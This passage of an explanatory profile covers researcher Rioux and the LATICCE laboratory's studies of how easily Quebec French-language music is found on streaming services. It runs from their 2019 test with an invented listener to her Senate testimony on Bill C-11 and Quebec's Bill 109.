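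Metadata matter at each step. The singer's distributor sends Spotify the recording with a title, a performer's name, a release date, a genre and usually a language. If her name is misspelled, the song may end up on another artist's page, where her fans won't find it. A wrong release date can keep it off the new-release playlist. Because a new song has little listening history, the software relies more on descriptions of it. If the only description is that the song is in French, the software can't use it to distinguish a Montreal rapper from one in Marseille.

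It's less clear how much improving metadata would help. In *Métadonnées*, Wells (2024) examines whether its quality and richness can make Quebec music harder to find. LATICCE has planned a project with French researchers on the effect of detailed metadata on streaming worldwide, and Rioux attended the first planning meeting in Paris in January 2023.

Quebec's statistical observatory for culture defined discoverability in 2017 as a work's capacity to let itself be found by people looking for it, and to reach people who didn't know it existed. Bisaillon, Boisnard and Rioux (2021), in *Découvrabilité de contenus*, object that this definition gives a song an ability that only living things have, and leaves out the people and software that determine what listeners see. They prefer to think of discoverability as a set of tools for regulators. In a study of Quebec literature, Obvia (2026), a research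 observatory on AI and digital technology, includes effective access in discoverability, along with presence, visibility and recommendation.

### LATICCE's team and Rioux's books on digital culture

Rioux dates LATICCE's work from 2018, the year after its founding. Besides its main grant, for measuring discoverability, the laboratory received $35,000 from Quebec's culture ministry for work on cooperation with France in 2019, according to CEIM. Mitacs later provided funding, and the federal research council gave $24,498 for a study of the pandemic's effects on the performing arts.

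Guy-Philippe Wells is the scientific director. Jean-Robert Bisaillon runs the music research and deals with the industry. In 2022 he was also a doctoral student working on filter bubbles, in which software keeps giving listeners more of what they already know. Brice Armel Simeu was the coordinator that year, according to LATICCE. Hafedh Mili, a computer scientist at UQAM, worked on the main grant. Industry partners, including the record producers' association ADISQ, helped build and check the lists of works. ADISQ wants stricter rules for streaming services, so the team's measurement methods deserve a close look.

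Rioux's books on the subject are also joint work. A year before *Culture en réseaux*, she published *Cultures, sociétés et numérique* (2017) with Destiny Tchéhouali and Felipe Verdugo. A third book, *La culture à l'ère du numérique* (2020), which she edited with Antonios Vlassis and Tchéhouali, is about platforms, norms and policies. Vlassis, who teaches at the University of Liège, has also written a bulletin for GRIC since 2020 on digital culture in trade agreements and national laws.

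### Testing three streaming services

From March to August 2019, LATICCE tested Spotify, Google Play Music and Apple Music with an invented listener, LATICCIA, a woman in her early thirties with a paid account on each service. For 21 weeks she listened only to French-language songs from Quebec, including popular songs and new urban music. The team recorded each service's suggestions and compared them with two lists, the week's official new releases and forty years of nominees for ADISQ's awards, Quebec's equivalent of the Grammys. Automated queries supplied much of the data, and people checked the results.

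The recommendation score is based on ten suggested songs. A song earns half a point if its main performer is on the list of past nominees, one point if the performer is a Quebecer singing in French, and one point if the song is an official new release of that week. Past nominees earn only half a point because too many familiar artists can bore a listener. The maximum is 25 points, and the team multiplies the total by four to get a mark out of 100.

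Spotify scored 40 in the week of 19 August, but a perfect score requires ten songs that all came out that week. Ten French-language Quebec songs by past nominees, none of them new, would score only 60, though a fan might be delighted with them. The score is therefore more useful for following one service over time than for judging whether it pleases its listeners. The overall index, which also includes presence and visibility, was 41.54 for Spotify that week and 32.35 for Apple.

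| Service | Playlist | What LATICCIA got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotify | Release Radar | The best suggestions overall, but many songs far from her taste |
| Google Play Music | J'ai de la chance ("I'm feeling lucky") | Suggestions from the first day and plenty of Quebec songs in French, but mostly the same established artists |
| Apple Music | New Music Mix | No automatic playlist for seven weeks, then a jumble of genres and languages |

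As Bisaillon and colleagues conclude, none of the services gave LATICCIA what she wanted. But she was one invented listener with very strict tastes, and most people who like Quebec songs also listen to other music. The playlists also weren't equivalent, since Spotify's and Apple's were for new music and Google's wasn't. Google has since closed Google Play Music.

The team has other arguments for regulation besides this test. Quebec's record industry sold 13 million CDs in 2005 and 3 million in 2019, and Bisaillon and colleagues estimate that streaming brings artists a quarter of what they used to earn. Radio stations have to play minimum amounts of local music, but online services were exempt. Netflix had argued that viewers decide what to watch, and that quotas would favour quantity over quality. Bisaillon and colleagues reply that Netflix's own research director attributed 80% of viewing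 to personalised recommendations, so the company could steer subscribers towards suitable local works at little cost. This weakens Netflix's argument, though some of those recommendations presumably led people to things they would have chosen anyway.

### What Rioux reported in 2021

*Être ou ne pas être découvrable* (Rioux, 2021) covers film and television as well as music, using a method called PVR (presence, visibility and recommendation). Most of the new Quebec music on Rioux's lists was in the catalogues, but the services rarely displayed it and recommended it even less. Older music did worse, and even former hits were often missing. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2019 test, in which Bisaillon and colleagues found very high presence and reported no exception for older songs. The results may differ because the studies used different lists.

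Film and television were in a worse position because the platforms had so few Quebec works. Better metadata or fairer algorithms wouldn't help much until the platforms bought more Quebec films, since algorithms can only recommend what is in the catalogue.

Rioux acknowledges that her figures leave out search engines, social networks, radio and word of mouth. This is a big gap for music, since many people first hear a song on TikTok and then look for it on Spotify. She also accepts that others can dispute her lists, because people disagree about what counts as local content.

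Four of her five recommendations are about research. She wants Quebec to build on its existing expertise, fund the index as a source of market intelligence, create a research hub and support work with other countries. LATICCE would be an obvious candidate for much of this money. The fifth is to connect cultural organisations. Rioux also writes that countries thinking of regulating the platforms are on the right track. Her tone had changed since 2015. She later recalled that France had wanted her to stress the threat from American technology companies that year, while she preferred to stress the opportunities. By 2021 she was calling the platforms' growing hold on young audiences a threat to Quebec's identity.

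Governments and lobby groups were already using LATICCE's work. In 2019 the laboratory wrote a report for Quebec's ministries of culture and international relations that made discoverability a priority for cooperation with France. In 2020 the French and Quebec culture ministries published their own report, available from Vie publique, in which they complained that recommendation algorithms were opaque to the public and to governments. Rioux believes her team influenced this joint effort. *Le défi de la découvrabilité* (2020), a guide by CDEC, a coalition of cultural organisations, also uses LATICCE's research to argue for regulation.

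### Her evidence to the Senate on Bill C-11

Bill C-11 extended Canada's broadcasting law to online services. Rioux testified about the bill before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications on 21 June 2022. She said that 75% to 85% of the music on her lists was present, depending on the platform, but that the share that was visible was dramatically lower and the share recommended was lower still. She dated her results to 2018, although the LATICCIA test took place in 2019.

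Rioux's main proposal was that regulators measure an algorithm's results, which they can do without knowing how it works. The CRTC could check whether Canadian works are present, visible and recommended on Spotify, and then set a target. Rioux didn't insist on her own method and expected the CRTC to use a different one. She also thought the responsibility should be shared, with record companies adapting to the platforms' standards and users learning that their clicks affect what they see next.

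Several senators worried about user choice. Pamela Wallin pointed out that algorithms already respond to what users do, and that nobody can make people watch something. Rioux agreed that the law can only create the potential for discovery, and said she wouldn't support a bill that forced content on people. She added that private companies already have authority over what people see, so rules could increase freedom and diversity.

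The bill ruled out interfering with algorithms, but a company that has to meet a target for recommendations will probably have to change its algorithm to do so. Rioux didn't address this difficulty. Patrimoine canadien's *Comité sénatorial permanent des transports et communications (TRCM)* (2022), in its summary of the hearing, includes a more modest idea from Konrad von Finckenstein, a former CRTC chair. The CRTC would leave viewers' choices unaltered but could require platforms to offer Canadian alternatives alongside them. This would achieve part of what Rioux wants with less risk to user choice.

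Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubted that there was a problem. He had opened new YouTube accounts in English and French, and within minutes YouTube was recommending more of what he liked. LATICCE tested far more carefully, using 21 weeks of records and a fixed scoring method, but it measured music services against a narrower standard. Neither test shows what happens to ordinary listeners. Researchers would need the platforms' own data to find that out.

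Geist also warned that the bill could affect how easily independent creators reach an audience. Many had succeeded on YouTube or TikTok without the broadcasting system and didn't want to join it. OpenMedia complained in *Your voice at committee* (2022) that the CRTC would gain the power to "artificially manipulate your feeds". Alain Saulnier, a retired communication professor who testified with Rioux, said that emerging artists in Quebec had not raised such concerns with him. When a senator asked about these artists, Rioux talked mainly about economic concentration, but she later said that independent artists in small niches struggle to get noticed on the big platforms.

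The trade objection is the hardest for her to answer. CUSMA exempts cultural industries, but it lets the United States retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. Rioux admitted that retaliation could cancel the gains, and hoped that support from other countries would restrain Washington. That was optimistic even in 2022, and the risk is greater now that Canada faces new American tariffs. She also conceded that Canadian artists could suffer abroad if other countries copied the law without coordinating their rules.

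### C-11 and Quebec's Bill 109 today

Bill C-11 became law in April 2023 as the Online Streaming Act. In 2024 the CRTC ordered foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue to support Canadian broadcasting. As of January 2026, the payments were on hold pending a Federal Court of Appeal ruling on the order, according to Obvia's *L'IA face à la diversité linguistique et culturelle* (2026). The money could help pay for new work, but the order doesn't make Quebec songs easier to find.

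Quebec went further in December 2025, when its National Assembly adopted Bill 109. The bill amends the province's charter of rights to include a right to discover and access original French-language cultural works, and creates an office in the culture ministry to enforce the law. Rioux, Wells and colleagues had called for such a right as the foundation of Quebec's cultural sovereignty online in a July 2024 brief to the government, *Encadrement législatif relatif à la découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones*. The law follows the same approach, but LATICCE wasn't the only group asking for action.

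In January 2026 the government still had to decide by regulation which platforms must register, what counts as French-language content and what quotas apply. It will need a way to measure compliance, and PVR could be a starting point. It may also have to defend the law in court, because broadcasting is traditionally a federal responsibility. Obvia adds that the law leaves out Indigenous languages.

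Supporters of the law can point out that French-speaking Quebec artists accounted for only 4.6% of the most-streamed tracks in Quebec in 2024, while their share of physical sales was about four times higher. Algorithms may not be the main reason for this gap, since people who still buy CDs are probably older than people who stream.

### Algorithms and AI

Rioux's public comments on AI mostly concern recommendation software. She gave a talk on the neutrality of algorithms in January 2021, and at the Senate she said that they are not neutral, citing a large literature on their biases. She said the government "should and must" demand more transparency about how algorithms work and what effects they have. She also said that companies take the wealth generated by people's data, and that the law should protect the public interest as well as individuals.

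On 23 September 2022 Rioux and Bisaillon attended the first meeting of an advisory committee at CEIMIA, an international centre of expertise on AI in Montreal. At the request of Quebec's culture ministry, CEIMIA was starting a project on French-language content. It planned to study how recommendation systems affect discoverability and to test a technical solution based on what it called empathetic AI. It hoped to promote tools for other under-represented languages later. LATICCE has published a description of the project but not Rioux's advice to the committee.

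Wells has written more directly about AI policy. In a 2025 note, *Vers une gouvernance éthique de l’intelligence artificielle*, he argues that AI could push local and minority works aside, but could also make them easier to find if regulation is transparent and democratic. Rioux is not a co-author of the note.

In May 2026 Rioux and Simeu held a 20-minute discussion on "algorithmic sovereignty" at LATICCE's conference in Montreal. Its subject was how to regain control of sources of information now that people ask chatbots their questions. Chatbots create a new version of the discoverability problem, because they usually suggest a few songs or films instead of showing a catalogue to browse. LATICCE's programme gives only the subject and the speakers' names, which isn't enough to attribute a position to Rioux.

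The conference was also the launch of OuiTogether, a set of applications from a company that Simeu founded and runs. He presented a search tool meant to deal with hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce, and a system for supplying AI agents with trusted data. Simeu was on the programme for all six afternoon sessions before the public discussion, including those with Rioux, Tchéhouali and Stéphane Paquin. Because a LATICCE researcher is selling the product and LATICCE hosted the launch, someone outside the laboratory should test whether OuiTogether makes Quebec works easier to find.
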